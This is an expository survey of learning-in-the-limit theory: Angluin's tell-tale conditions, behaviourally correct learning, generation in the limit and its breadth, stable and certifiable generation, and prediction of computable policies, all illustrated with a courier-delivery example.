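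Condition 2 is necessary for every learner, including behaviourally correct ones. If a learner succeeds on L, there is a locking sequence σ of members of L after which its hypotheses stay correct for L, whatever further members arrive. The examples in σ form a tell-tale. If they did not, some target L′ strictly inside L would contain all of them. Then σ followed by a text for L′ would also be a text for L′, and the learner would fail on it by describing L forever. This argument does not rely on computability, so it can also be used to prove that no learner, computable or not, can learn a given class. *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) uses it this way for a class of string patterns.

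### When an algorithm can list the tell-tales

Under Condition 1, Angluin's learner settles on one target. After n examples, it runs the listing algorithm for n steps on each of the first n targets. It then guesses the first target that contains all the examples seen and whose tell-tale elements listed so far are all among those examples.

To see why this works, let L be the target and j its first position in the family. The tell-tale for L is finite, so all of it eventually appears in the text, and position j passes the test from then on. Every earlier position i eventually fails, for one of two reasons. If L has a member outside L_i, position i fails permanently once that member appears in the text. If L lies strictly inside L_i, the tell-tale for L_i has a member outside L, and position i fails permanently once the algorithm has listed that member. There are only finitely many earlier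 positions, so the learner settles on j.

The converse also holds, so an indexed family is explanatorily learnable exactly when it satisfies Condition 1. Given a learner that settles, we can build an algorithm that lists a tell-tale for any target L by searching for a locking sequence. The algorithm starts with a sequence of members of L. Whenever it finds further members that would make the learner change its hypothesis, it appends them and the next member of L to the sequence. By the earlier argument for locking sequences, this can happen only finitely often, and the numbers in the final sequence form a tell-tale.

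A learner that eventually settles may first guess too large a target, then switch to a smaller one even though no example contradicted its guess. Suppose that for each program k, one target contains all pairs (k, 0), (k, 1), (k, 2), …. If program k halts on its own number after t steps, the pairs up to (k, m) also form a target, for each m from 1 to t. A learner can guess the full set while program k is still running. If the program halts, only finitely many smaller targets are possible, and the learner switches to the smallest one that contains all the examples so far, unless an example goes past (k, t).

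Lange and colleagues call a learner conservative if it abandons a hypothesis only when an example contradicts it, and they report a proof that no conservative learner succeeds on this class. Suppose we show such a learner the pairs in order until, after (k, m), it outputs a hypothesis containing all of them and at least one later pair. If program k were going to halt after more than m steps, the pairs up to (k, m) would be a target, and the learner would keep a hypothesis that is too large because no example would contradict it. So program k either halts within m steps or never halts. We could find out which by running it for m steps, and that would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Conservative learning is possible exactly when an algorithm can list each tell-tale and then stop, though the family it works with may have to include sets outside the class. An inspector therefore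 can't always demand a learner that changes its account only when a demonstration contradicts it.

### When no algorithm can list them

A learner can learn to behave correctly without Condition 1. Tell-tales must exist, but the learner doesn't need a way to find them. In *Synthesizing enumeration techniques for language learning* (1996), Baliga, Case and Jain proved that an indexed family is BC learnable exactly when Condition 2 holds, a result they call surprising. The journal version, *The Synthesis of Language Learners* (1999), repeats the result.

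A family of sets built from programs that print at most one line per step shows the difference. For each program e, let A_e be the set of all pairs (e, 0), (e, 1), (e, 2), …. For each k ≥ 1, if e never prints a k-th line, let B_{e,k} be A_e. If e prints its k-th line at step s, let B_{e,k} contain the pairs (e, x) with x ≤ s. If e prints another line at a later step t, B_{e,k} also contains the triple (e, k, t), called a mark.

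Suppose program 7 prints lines only at steps 3 and 10. The set B_{7,1} contains the pairs up to (7, 3) and the mark (7, 1, 10), so it doesn't lie inside A_7. The set B_{7,2} contains the pairs up to (7, 10) and no mark, so it does lie inside A_7. Every later B_{7,k} equals A_7. A tell-tale for A_7 must therefore include a pair beyond (7, 10). If program 7 printed lines forever, every B_{7,k} would contain a mark, and any one pair would be a tell-tale for A_7.

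The same algorithm decides membership for every set in the family. To test a pair (e, x), it runs program e up to step x and counts the lines. To test a mark, it runs the program up to the step given in the mark. Every target has a tell-tale, since each B_{e,k} is either finite or equal to A_e.

No algorithm can list these tell-tales. If one could, we could use it to guess whether any given program prints for ever, changing our guess only finitely many times. Let m be the largest number listed so far in the tell-tale for A_e. We answer "for ever" if program e has printed a line after step m, and "not for ever" otherwise. The tell-tale is finite, so m eventually stops changing, and the answers settle on the truth. But no such method can be right about every program, because we can write a program that applies the method to itself and prints a line whenever the current answer is "not for ever".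 If the answers settle on "not for ever", the program prints for ever, and if they settle on "for ever", it stops printing. A learner that settled on this family would give us an algorithm for listing the tell-tales, so no such learner exists.

A behaviourally correct learner copes because its hypothesis can depend on whether a program will ever print another line, even though the learner doesn't know if it will. Suppose the learner has seen only pairs for program e, and let n be the largest second number among them. If program e prints no line at step n, the learner guesses A_e. If it does, the learner outputs a program for the set that contains the pairs up to (e, n), and all later pairs too if program e ever prints another line. As soon as a mark (e, k, t) appears, the learner guesses B_{e,k} and never changes its guess again.

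If the target is a set B_{e,k} that has no mark and differs from A_e, n eventually reaches the step of the last line. No further line follows, so the hypothesis describes exactly the pairs up to that step. If the target is A_e and the program prints only finitely many lines, n eventually passes the last one and the learner guesses A_e. If the program prints for ever, each conditional hypothesis also describes A_e, because there is always another line. The learner is right every time, but on an ordered text it keeps writing new conditional hypotheses and can never confirm that they all describe A_e.

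A similar method works for any indexed family that satisfies Condition 2. After n examples, the candidates are those of the first n targets that contain every example so far. Let C be the last candidate that lies inside all earlier ones. Once the examples have included the true target's tell-tale and ruled out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain the true target, C must equal the true target. C then lies inside the true target and contains its tell-tale, so C can't be smaller than the true target.

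A computable learner can't confirm that one infinite set lies inside another, although it can find a counterexample if there is one. So it outputs a program that carries out the comparison. For s = 1, 2, 3, …, the program finds the last candidate whose members up to s all belong to every earlier candidate, and accepts those members. They all belong to the target, so the program accepts nothing wrong. Eventually the false candidates fail the comparison, and the program accepts the rest of the target.

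### Why the gap is computational

Angluin's learner uses Condition 1 only to obtain the tell-tales. If the learner doesn't have to be an algorithm, we can give it the complete table of tell-tales from the start. It then guesses the first target that contains all the examples and whose tell-tale is among them, and it settles, for the same reason as before. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) states this using an oracle, a hypothetical device that supplies tell-tales on request: Condition 2 is enough for settling with the oracle, but not on its own.

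An unlimited learner can therefore settle on one description for exactly those indexed families on which some algorithm can learn to behave correctly. Whenever correct behaviour is learnable, the examples contain enough information to fix that description. An algorithm that fails to settle does so because it can't determine when it has seen enough examples.

This argument requires a countable class, one whose targets can be arranged in a list. *Uncountable Automatic Classes and Learning* (Jain, Luo and colleagues, 2009) studies classes too large to list. The learner reads examples and outputs finite automata, which check whether a proposed, infinitely long description fits the target. When the learner cannot see the proposed description, BC learning still requires only tell-tales, but explanatory learning also requires a countable class. An explanatory learner must settle on a different automaton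 for each target, and there are only countably many finite automata, too few for an uncountable class.

### Conditions a designer can check

No general test can determine whether a class is learnable. *Learning Theory in the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (2013) measures how far this question is from being decidable, on a scale where the halting problem is at level 1. For suitably restricted families, the question of whether a learner exists is at level 3 for finite learning, level 4 for explanatory learning and level 5 for behaviourally correct learning. Designers therefore need simpler conditions that guarantee success.

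The simplest case is when there are only finitely many possible goals. Each target L then has a tell-tale, formed by taking, for every smaller target inside L, one member of L which that smaller target lacks. Jain, Stephan and Zeugmann (2020) describe a learner that doesn't need a table of tell-tales in *On the Amount of Nonconstructivity in Learning Formal Languages from Text*. It compares the targets on a growing initial part of the list of all possible strings, discards any target that lacks an example seen so far, and picks the one with the fewest unseen strings in that part.

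Any indexed family becomes learnable with a little extra information. A learner that knows an upper bound on the target's position in the list has only finitely many targets to consider. The bound can be very loose, so the number of bits needed to convey it can grow arbitrarily slowly along the list. For the regular languages, though, no fixed number of bits is enough.

Even with a finite class of goals, a learner may still need an impractical number of examples. If a city has 10,000 sites and every non-empty subset is a possible goal, the only tell-tale for "any site" is the full set of 10,000. The learner will settle, but it can't safely conclude that the courier accepts every site until it has seen a delivery to each one.

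The guarantee also assumes that the learner can remember its examples. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) proves that three targets are enough to defeat a learner that remembers only its last guess and must choose each guess from those three. In one such case, the targets are the multiples of 3 together with 1, with 2, or with both. The learner has to remember whether it has seen neither extra number, only 1, only 2, or both, but it can't record four possibilities with only three guesses.

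Angluin's condition of finite thickness, which requires that each item belong to only finitely many targets, allows infinite classes. The first example therefore leaves only finitely many possibilities. If no target appears twice in the list, a learner can guess the intersection of all the targets among the first n that fit the examples. The set of fitting targets eventually stops changing. It then consists of the true target and possibly other targets that contain it, so the intersection is the true target.

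Suppose the courier either insists on one site or accepts any site. Each site then belongs to just two targets, so the class has finite thickness. Any two different sites form a tell-tale for "any site". Lange and colleagues report that finite thickness also makes unions of up to k targets learnable, for any fixed k, so a designer can also allow lists of up to k sites. The learner guesses the sites it has seen, and changes to "any site" when the (k + 1)-th different site appears. With k = 5, six different sites are enough to identify "any site", however many sites there are. Without a limit on the length of the list, the class becomes Gold's and is unlearnable.

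The limit is an assumption about couriers that the demonstrations can't establish. If the courier's real list has eight sites, the learner with k = 5 will settle on "any site", and no demonstration will give it a reason to change.

Where no such limit is reasonable, a designer can accept a weaker kind of answer or add information to the data. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies learners that output k guesses at a time, one of which must be right, and uses a weaker form of Angluin's condition to characterize what they can learn. For the delivery problem with unlimited lists, two guesses are enough: "any site" and "exactly the sites seen so far". One of them eventually becomes right and stays right, but the learner doesn't know which. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) instead adds a trace to each example, which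 is extra information that depends on both the example and the target. The learner can then distinguish a target from a smaller one that contains its tell-tale if the smaller one gives at least one of its members a different trace.

### The choice of hypotheses

Whether a learner can settle does not depend on how it writes its hypotheses, provided they cover the class. It may use positions in the given list, positions in another list where one algorithm decides membership for every entry, or arbitrary programs. Jain, Stephan and Ye (2007) explain in *Prescribed Learning of Indexed Families* why the choice of list doesn't matter. A learner can translate a position in one list into a position in another by choosing the first entry that agrees with the original on all items checked so far, and this choice eventually stops changing. For conservative or confident learning, how the hypotheses are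 written can matter.

Behaviourally correct (BC) learning does depend on which hypotheses are permitted. Lange and colleagues prove that if every hypothesis must come from a list with one common decision algorithm, BC learners can learn exactly the same indexed families as explanatory (Ex) learners. Given such a BC learner, a second learner keeps its current hypothesis as long as it contains every example and agrees with the BC learner's latest hypothesis on the first n strings. A wrong hypothesis eventually fails this test, while a correct one adopted after the BC learner has stopped making mistakes never does. So some papers on indexed families state that Ex and BC are equal and others that BC is more powerful, depending on which hypotheses they permit.

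The gap Berger and colleagues found with decision procedures is compatible with this, because their class is not an indexed family. Each set in the class is decidable, but no single algorithm decides membership in all of them.

Requiring one algorithm that decides membership for every hypothesis excludes conditional descriptions such as "the pairs up to (7, 10), and all later pairs too if program 7 prints again". Such a hypothesis always describes a decidable set, but no general method can determine whether it includes a given later pair, because that would require knowing whether the program will print another line. Under this requirement, every indexed family that remains learnable has a learner that settles on one account, but families such as the printing programs are no longer learnable at all.

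## Acting correctly without describing the target

If some target in a class has no tell-tale, no learner can eventually describe every target in the class correctly from positive examples. A learner may still be able to act correctly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that for every countable list of infinite targets, some algorithm eventually produces only new members of the target. They called this generation in the limit.

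The learner knows the list L₁, L₂, … and can test whether a given item belongs to a given set on the list. It reads a text for one of these sets, the target K. After seeing a set S_t of t examples, it outputs an item a_t. It succeeds if, from some point on, a_t always lies in K but not in S_t. Nobody tells the learner whether an output was right. The targets must be infinite, because otherwise the learner would run out of new items. In the delivery problem, the learner reads a log of sites where the courier has delivered, and each evening it proposes an acceptable site that is not yet in the log.

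### Why a generator always exists

Suppose there are three candidates, listed in this order: A accepts any site, B accepts even-numbered sites, and C accepts multiples of 3. A learner that keeps the first candidate that fits the log can go on making mistakes forever. If the courier is C, every entry also fits A, so the learner keeps A and may continue to propose sites such as 5, which C rejects.

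Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method discards the candidates that are inconsistent with the log and goes through the rest in order. It keeps a candidate only if that candidate lies inside every earlier candidate that is consistent with the log. The kept candidates are therefore nested, and the learner proposes a new site from the last and smallest of them.

Suppose the log is 12, 6, 18, which fits all three candidates. The learner keeps A, and it keeps B, the even sites, because B lies inside A. It leaves out C, the multiples of 3, because some of them are odd. It then proposes even sites, which are all acceptable if the courier is A or B. If the courier is C, some proposals, such as site 2, are wrong, but an odd multiple of 3 will eventually appear in the log and rule out B. The learner then keeps A and C and proposes only multiples of 3. If the courier is A but visits only even sites for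 the first ten years, the learner's guess is wrong throughout that time, but every site it proposes is acceptable.

The general proof starts with the candidates listed before K. Each one that lacks some member of K drops out once that member appears in the text. There are only finitely many of these candidates, so eventually all those that remain contain K. After t examples the learner considers the first t candidates, so it eventually considers K too. Once both conditions hold, the learner always keeps K. The last candidate it keeps is then either K or a later one that lies inside K, so all its members are acceptable.

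The behaviourally correct learner for indexed families in the previous section chooses the same candidate. In that case, the tell-tale guarantees that the candidate isn't smaller than the target. Without a tell-tale, the candidate may stay smaller forever, but this doesn't matter for a learner that only has to make proposals.

No algorithm can confirm in general that one infinite set lies inside another, so the computable version compares the candidates only on the first m items and proposes one of those items. Once the learner keeps K, any of the first m items that belongs to the last kept candidate also belongs to K, so the proposal is valid even if the full sets are not nested. The algorithm increases m until it finds a new item.

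For a finite list of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved the stronger result that the learner can produce valid new items for ever after seeing a certain number of different examples, and that this number can be known in advance. The learner chooses new items that belong to every candidate still consistent with the examples. With A, B and C it needs no examples, because multiples of 6 belong to all three. There is no such bound for identifying the correct candidate, since a log of a thousand even sites fits both A and B.

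When the list of candidates is infinite, this cautious rule can leave the learner with no new site to propose. For example, if the candidates are "any site except k" for each site k, the logged sites are the only ones allowed by every candidate that fits the log. To propose a new site, the learner then has to choose one that some remaining candidate excludes.

### Valid but narrow

Suppose couriers come in types 0, 1, 2, …, and type n accepts sites 0 to n and every multiple of 2ⁿ, so type 0 accepts every site. Let a type 0 courier visit the sites in numerical order, and let the learner always propose the smallest new site accepted by the last candidate it keeps. After the learner reads sites 0 to n, the last candidate is type n, whose smallest new site is 2ⁿ. The learner therefore proposes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Every proposal is valid, but the learner proposes only 20 of the first million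 sites.

Its guess also shrinks, because type n accepts only about one site in 2ⁿ. No learner could avoid all such errors, because every finite set of sites that fits type 0 also fits some higher type, so type 0 has no tell-tale. This class therefore cannot be learned in the behaviourally correct sense, which requires a complete description of the target at every step from some point on. A generator does not need to describe the target, and if it does guess a description, the set described only has to lie inside the target.

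*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes one short sentence of praise in English, then repeats it forever, adding another "very" each time. Such a program could run without ever writing an invalid sentence.

An agent that meets this standard may act acceptably forever while using only a narrow range of the acceptable acts. Someone who checked each act would find no errors, but would not learn which other acts were acceptable. Examining the agent's internals might not reveal them either, because the agent can succeed without containing a description of the full set of acceptable acts.

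### How much of the target valid output can cover

For the most demanding kind of coverage, the generator must, from some point on, output the set of all members of the target not yet seen. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) call this exact breadth in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, and prove that it is possible if and only if every target has a tell-tale. For indexed families, behaviourally correct learning is possible under exactly the same condition.

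The proof that tell-tales are necessary extends the switching construction behind Gold's theorem. If L has no tell-tale, the examples can come from a smaller target inside L and switch to another each time the generator's output matches the current one. On the resulting text for L, the output is wrong infinitely often. The same argument applies to any score that must be strictly better for the true target than for every other candidate. If the true target has no tell-tale, no generator can even guarantee that its hallucination rate (the share of its output that is invalid) is lowest for that target.

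Kalavasis and colleagues also studied approximate breadth, which allows the generator to miss finitely many members. This weakens the condition, so a smaller target may contain a larger one's tell-tale if it lacks only finitely many of the larger one's members. The class containing "any site" and, for each k, "any site except k" meets the weaker condition, although "any site" has no tell-tale in the ordinary sense. The list method guesses "any site except the smallest one not yet logged", which misses at most one acceptable site. The courier types fail the weaker condition because each higher type lacks infinitely many of the sites that type 0 accepts, and the regular languages also fail it.

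Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead asked for a generator that produces a fixed share of the target. They put the target's members in order and measured the fraction of the first N that the generator outputs before they appear in the data. The lower density is the limit inferior of this fraction as N grows, so a lower density of 1/8 means the fraction eventually stays above any number less than 1/8. They found a generator that achieves at least 1/8 for every countable list, and later raised this to 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

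No deterministic generator can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows the target, because each new example may be the smallest member of the target that neither the data nor the generator has yet produced. With C outputs per example, the limit is C/(C + 1). The limit of 1/2 therefore comes from the counting rule, under which the generator gets no credit for items that appear in the data first.

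Cai and colleagues reach one half with a small change to the original method. Their generator considers further candidates only after its guess has stayed the same for a long time, and the required wait grows exponentially. When the type 0 courier visits sites in order, the log already excludes type n by the time the generator considers it, so the guess stays at "any site" except perhaps at the start. If the generator may choose at random and the order of the examples can't depend on its choices, the best guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent.

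A generator that covers much of the target over time may still describe it poorly at some steps. Kleinberg and Wei also studied generators that guess a candidate at each step and whose guesses eventually all lie inside the target. Such a generator can guess candidates of density 1 in the target infinitely often. But for some lists, every such generator must also keep returning to guesses whose density tends to zero. By contrast, a behaviourally correct learner's guesses would all equal the target from some point on.

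Averages over initial stretches can also hide large gaps. A generator that covered every site except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k for each k would have a lower density of 1 but miss longer and longer runs of neighbouring sites. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, proved that for some lists every eventually valid generator must omit almost everything in arbitrarily large regions of the target.

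*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, November 2026) works out how large a share of the target a generator can guarantee to cover in every sufficiently large region. When the items lie along a line, the best possible share for a target can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the other candidates, and one generator achieves the best share for every target at once. When the items lie in a plane or a higher-dimensional space, better coverage of one possible target can force worse coverage of another, in which case a designer would have to decide which possible goals matter most.

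### Incomplete logs and limited memory

A real log may never include some acceptable sites. Kleinberg and Wei proved in their work on partial enumeration that generation is still possible when the learner sees only an infinite part of the target. If that part has lower density α in the target, the generator's output can achieve a lower density of α/2.

Describing even a safe part of the target can be harder than acting correctly. Suppose the courier accepts every site except one odd-numbered site, and the log contains only even-numbered sites. Every candidate of the form "any site except k", with k odd, fits the log however long it grows, so no learner is guaranteed to eventually name a candidate that contains only accepted sites. But if the learner proposes an unlogged site numbered above t on each day t, its proposals are all valid once t passes the rejected site's number.

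The guarantee depends on knowing which items are positive examples. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies unlabelled pairs, each containing one member and one non-member. Suppose the courier accepts either only odd sites or only even ones. The pairs (0, 1), (2, 3), (4, 5), … fit both possibilities, and no site is acceptable under both, so no generator can succeed in both cases.

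Memory affects description and generation differently. A learner that must describe the target and remembers only its last guess can fail with just three candidate targets, as the previous section explained. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* gives, for every countable list of candidates, a generator that remembers nothing and sees only the latest example. The result requires that each example appear only finitely often and that the generator output an infinite set instead of a single item. Starting from the beginning of the list, the generator takes the candidates that contain the latest example and intersects as many as it can while keeping the intersection infinite, up to a limit set by the example's number.

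Lack of memory reduces coverage more. Suppose the candidates are "any site", "odd sites" and "even sites". When the latest example is odd, a generator without memory can't rule out "odd sites", so it can safely output only odd sites, and the same applies to even ones. If the courier actually accepts any site, the generator therefore covers at most half of the acceptable sites at any one time.

In the worst case with k candidates, the share of the target that a generator without memory can guarantee to output infinitely often is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ items from k − 1. This is 1/2 for three candidates, 1/6 for five and 1/252 for eleven. Remembering the most recent examples doesn't improve the guarantee, because long runs of uninformative examples can push the useful ones out. Letting the generator choose which examples to store does help, and k − 2 stored examples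 are enough to reach full density infinitely often. For infinite lists of candidates, generators with these kinds of limited memory cannot in general guarantee any positive share.

A learner may also need little memory if its description is allowed to be slightly inaccurate. For any finite list of candidates, a learner that remembers only its last guess can settle on one that differs from the target in at most finitely many items.

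Learning is also harder if the learner's own proposals enter the log. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of computer-checked results on generation, includes a proof that, in this setting, there are three targets that no single deterministic generator can handle, even with unlimited memory. The proof applies to generators that must choose their output sets from a fixed list and eventually keep them inside the target.

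### Settling on an output and knowing that it is valid

A generator that outputs sets is stable if its output set eventually stops changing. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter requirement, certifiability. A certifiable generator must eventually issue a certificate, which it may do only if its current output lies inside every candidate that fits the examples so far. It can then keep that output forever, so every certifiably generatable class is also stably generatable.

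In October 2026, Mansouri and colleagues characterized both properties using a witness for each target L, which is a finite set T_L of members of L. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) had given a similar condition for ordinary generation a month earlier. In any countable class, the table's condition for identification is equivalent to the existence of tell-tales.

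| Property | Condition that some choice of witnesses must meet |
|---|---|
| Generation in the limit | for any finite set of examples, the targets that contain it and whose witnesses lie within it have infinitely many members in common |
| Stable generation | targets with the same witness have infinitely many members in common, and two targets that contain each other's witnesses have the same witness |
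| Certifiable generation | for each L, all the targets that contain T_L have infinitely many members in common |
| Identification, ignoring computability | two different targets never contain each other's witnesses |

The condition for stable generation is sufficient because, once the whole witness for the target K has appeared, the generator's output no longer depends on which candidate it picks. The generator picks any candidate L that fits the examples and whose witness has also appeared. Then L contains K's witness and K contains L's, so the two witnesses must be the same. The generator outputs the intersection of all targets that have that witness, which is infinite and lies inside K. To show that the condition is also necessary, Mansouri and colleagues built the witnesses from sequences after which a stable generator no longer changes its output, as in the earlier arguments with locking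 sequences.

The class containing the candidate "any site except k" for every k is stably generatable. A generator can output "any site except the smallest one not yet logged", which settles on the target. The class is not certifiably generatable because, whatever candidates fit a finite log, the only sites that all of them allow are those already logged.

Adding "any site" to the class makes stable generation impossible. Let T be the witness for "any site". For every k outside T, "any site" and "any site except k" each contain the other's witness, so they must have the same witness. But all these targets have only the finite set T in common.

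Every class that a learner can identify is stably generatable, because the generator can output the set that the learner identifies. However, some stably generatable classes can't be identified. Suppose sites are numbered from west to east along a road that is endless in both directions. The courier delivers at regular intervals, either along the whole road or eastward from some starting point. After seeing deliveries at two sites i < j, a generator can certify i + 2(j − i), i + 3(j − i) and so on. But no learner can identify every target, because any finite set of sites that fits "every site on the road" also fits "every site from a eastward" for some a.

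Mansouri and colleagues also ask how many well-chosen examples a teacher needs to guarantee success, regardless of their order or what other examples appear with them. For ordinary generation from a countable list, one is enough. Stable and certifiable generation can need any number. Suppose a town has infinitely many sites on each bank of a river, and a courier accepts either every site in town, or every site on one bank and at most two on the other. Three accepted sites on the north bank certify the whole north bank, but two sites never certify any others, because a courier who accepts the whole north bank and one who accepts the whole south bank can both accept those two and have no other site in common.

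Identifying a target can take far more examples than generating correct outputs. Suppose the courier accepts either every site or every site except one of the first 10,000. If the courier accepts every site, a learner must see all of the first 10,000 accepted to be sure there is no exception. A learner that only has to propose acceptable sites needs no examples, because it can choose sites beyond the first 10,000.

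If the learner may also ask each day whether the courier accepts one particular site, every countable list becomes stably generatable. Some lists are still not certifiably generatable, including some on which a learner could identify every target.

Stable generation resembles explanatory learning, because in both the learner eventually settles on one answer. Certifiable generation resembles finite learning, because in both the learner signals when it has finished. If infinite targets can be finitely learned, they can also be certifiably generated, because each target then has a finite set of examples that no other target contains. But the answer a generator settles on or certifies may cover only a tiny part of the target.

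Stable generation also differs from explanatory learning because it doesn't require a fixed description. Mansouri and colleagues ignore computability and treat a generator's output as a set, so a generator could write a different program for the same set every day and still count as stable, whereas an explanatory learner must eventually keep one program. In this respect stable generation is closer to behaviourally correct learning, and stability alone doesn't guarantee an inspector one final program to examine.

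Tell-tales are needed again when a generator must have both stability and breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a stable generator with approximate breadth exists exactly when every target has a tell-tale, which is also the condition for exact breadth. For the class of "any site" and "any site except k", a generator can reach a point after which it misses at most one acceptable site at each step, but for some targets and texts it must keep changing its set of outputs for ever.

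## Predicting an expert's moves and learning to win from them

Unlike a generator, which only has to act acceptably, an imitator has to do what the demonstrator would do. A courier who always acts the same way after the same history follows a deterministic policy. If a program can compute each action from the history, that policy is a computable function from histories to actions. An algorithm can number all finite histories and all actions, so we can treat the policy as a function f from natural numbers to natural numbers.

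Each demonstration is then a pair: a history and the action the courier took after it. Each pair also rules out the other actions, as at a junction where the courier always takes the same exit, so the data work like labelled examples. The theory usually assumes that every history eventually appears in the record, which is unrealistic because a courier has only one first day. The assumption is harmless if only the date changes from day to day. Then f(n) is the courier's action on day n, and one endless run shows the whole function.

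### Predicting tomorrow's action

A predictor is an algorithm that reads f(0), …, f(n) and returns a guess for f(n + 1). A class of functions is learnable in the behaviourally correct (BC) sense exactly when some predictor makes only finitely many errors on each function in the class. Running forever without answering counts as an error. The predictor may do anything on functions outside the class.

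One half of the proof turns a BC learner into a predictor. Each evening, the predictor runs the learner's current hypothesis on tomorrow's date. Once the hypotheses are all correct, so are the predictions. The other half turns a predictor into a BC learner. Suppose the predictor makes its last error on day 9. From then on, the learner can output a program that contains the record so far, runs the predictor to get the next day's action, adds that action to the record, and repeats until it reaches the requested day. Every step is correct, so the program describes the whole policy. Its text changes daily because the record inside it grows.

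Gold proved that no algorithm learns every total computable function in the explanatory (Ex) sense, where "total" means that the function has a value for every input. A short proof using prediction covers BC learning too. Suppose some predictor P made only finitely many errors on every such function. We can then construct a courier, using only the actions 0 and 1, on whom P errs infinitely often. In each stage, the courier first searches for a number k such that P returns an answer when given the record so far followed by k zeros. Such a k exists because a courier who took action 0 for ever from that point would also have a computable policy, and P would eventually predict it. The courier takes action 0 for k days and then takes the action that P does not predict. This policy is computable, and P is wrong about the last action of every stage.

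So no program can learn to imitate every computable demonstrator, even if it sees the whole policy and can keep revising its hypothesis forever. A learner that didn't have to be an algorithm could succeed by going through a list of all total computable functions and guessing the first one that fits the data so far. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) uses a diagonal argument to show that no algorithm can produce that list. Given any computable list of total functions, we can define a function whose n-th value is one more than the n-th value of the n-th function on the list. This new function is computable and total, but it differs from every function on the list.

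### Predictors and policies that always answer

A designer would probably want a predictor that returns an answer for every possible record, but this requirement limits what it can learn. Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994), in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*, explain that such predictors succeed exactly on the classes that lie inside a computable list of total functions. If a predictor always answers, we can list the functions it generates from each possible finite record, and this list includes every function it eventually predicts correctly. Conversely, a learner with such a list can settle on the first function that fits the record and predict with it.

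The restriction rules out some classes that are otherwise very easy to learn. Suppose each courier's first action is the number of a program for that courier's whole policy. A learner can take this number as its answer on day 0 and never revise it. But for any predictor that always answers, there is a courier who truthfully announces a program on day 0 and then acts differently from what the predictor outputs on every later day. Running the announced program would predict this courier perfectly, but a faulty program announced by another courier might run for ever.

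An inspector might similarly require every policy the learner hypothesizes to give an action for every history. If the learner meets this requirement on the record of every courier in the class, even with its early wrong guesses, the difference between Ex and BC disappears. A second learner can keep the earliest of the first learner's hypotheses that the record has not yet contradicted. A wrong policy that always gives an action must give a wrong one somewhere, so the record eventually contradicts it, and the second learner settles on the earliest correct hypothesis. Case and colleagues prove that this remains true even if each of the first learner's eventual hypotheses may contain finitely many errors. Some classes are BC learnable but not Ex learnable, so no learner that meets the requirement can learn them.

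### Harrington's universal learner

A single learner can imitate every total computable function if each hypothesis may be wrong on finitely many inputs. Leo Harrington found such a learner, which for each function eventually outputs only hypotheses with at most finitely many errors.

One such learner leaves most of the computation to its hypothesis, the program it outputs after n days. To find the action for day x, the hypothesis runs each of the first n programs on every recorded day, for at most x steps each time. It then uses the first program that reproduces the whole record within this limit to compute the action. If none does, it outputs 0.

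Let e be the smallest number of any program for the courier's policy. Each program before e gives a wrong action or no action on some day. Once the record includes one such day for each of these programs, none of them can pass the test, however many steps it gets. From then on, every hypothesis gives the right action for all but finitely many days, because program e passes once x is large enough.

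This guarantee still allows errors on the next few days. If program e can't reproduce the record within a number of steps equal to tomorrow's date, the hypothesis may use a wrong program for tomorrow. No design can remove this problem. If a universal learner's hypotheses were eventually always right about the next day, they would give a single predictor that works for every computable function, which Gold's theorem rules out. So for some couriers the learner is wrong about tomorrow infinitely often, although every hypothesis after a certain point is right about almost all of the future. A design can make runs of m wrong predictions increasingly rare, but it can't prevent them for every courier.

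Case and colleagues collect results showing that each extra error permitted in a hypothesis makes more classes learnable, but that no fixed number of errors is enough for a universal learner, which must learn all computable functions.

Errors are less serious when the learner settles on one policy. If that policy has finitely many errors, the learner can attach the record so far as a list of corrections, and the corrected policy is right for ever once the last error has appeared in the record. Because the list keeps growing, this turns an Ex learner with finitely many errors into a BC learner with none. If every hypothesis always gives an action and there is a known limit on the errors, the learner can still settle, because it needs to revise its policy only when it finds another error. A learner that makes at most one mind change and ends with at most three errors can be replaced by one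 that makes at most seven mind changes and ends with none. Case and colleagues prove that for some classes six would not be enough.

### Information about the expert's computation

An observer often sees more than the demonstrator's final action. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* studies what a learner gains from information about how the demonstrator arrived at that action. The learner only has to be right on inputs that can appear in the record, so the results also apply when a courier never reaches some situations.

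A learner can overcome Gold's obstacle if it knows roughly how long the demonstrator took. Suppose the record includes, for each answer, an upper bound on the number of steps the demonstrator needed, accurate up to an unknown constant factor. The learner can then settle on a correct program for any function that a Turing machine computes, including functions that have no value on some inputs. A Turing machine is the standard model of a computer, with a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape for reading and writing.

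The learner tries C = 1, 2, 3, … in turn. For each C it runs the first C programs on the recorded inputs, allowing C times the stated bound. It stops when a program reproduces every recorded answer in time, and outputs the first one that does. C can't grow forever, because some correct program passes once C is large enough. When C has stopped growing, only finitely many programs are left. Each one that is wrong or too slow on some input eventually fails, and the learner settles on one that never fails. Without time bounds, a program that has not yet answered might still do so, and the learner could never rule it out.

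The learner can use the same method with only inputs and outputs if it knows in advance what kind of time limit the demonstrator obeys. For example, it can learn all functions computable in polynomial time. If the demonstrator is not a Turing machine, this result also assumes that a Turing machine can simulate it with limited delay. The method is far from practical because the search can take more than exponential time in the size of the correct program.

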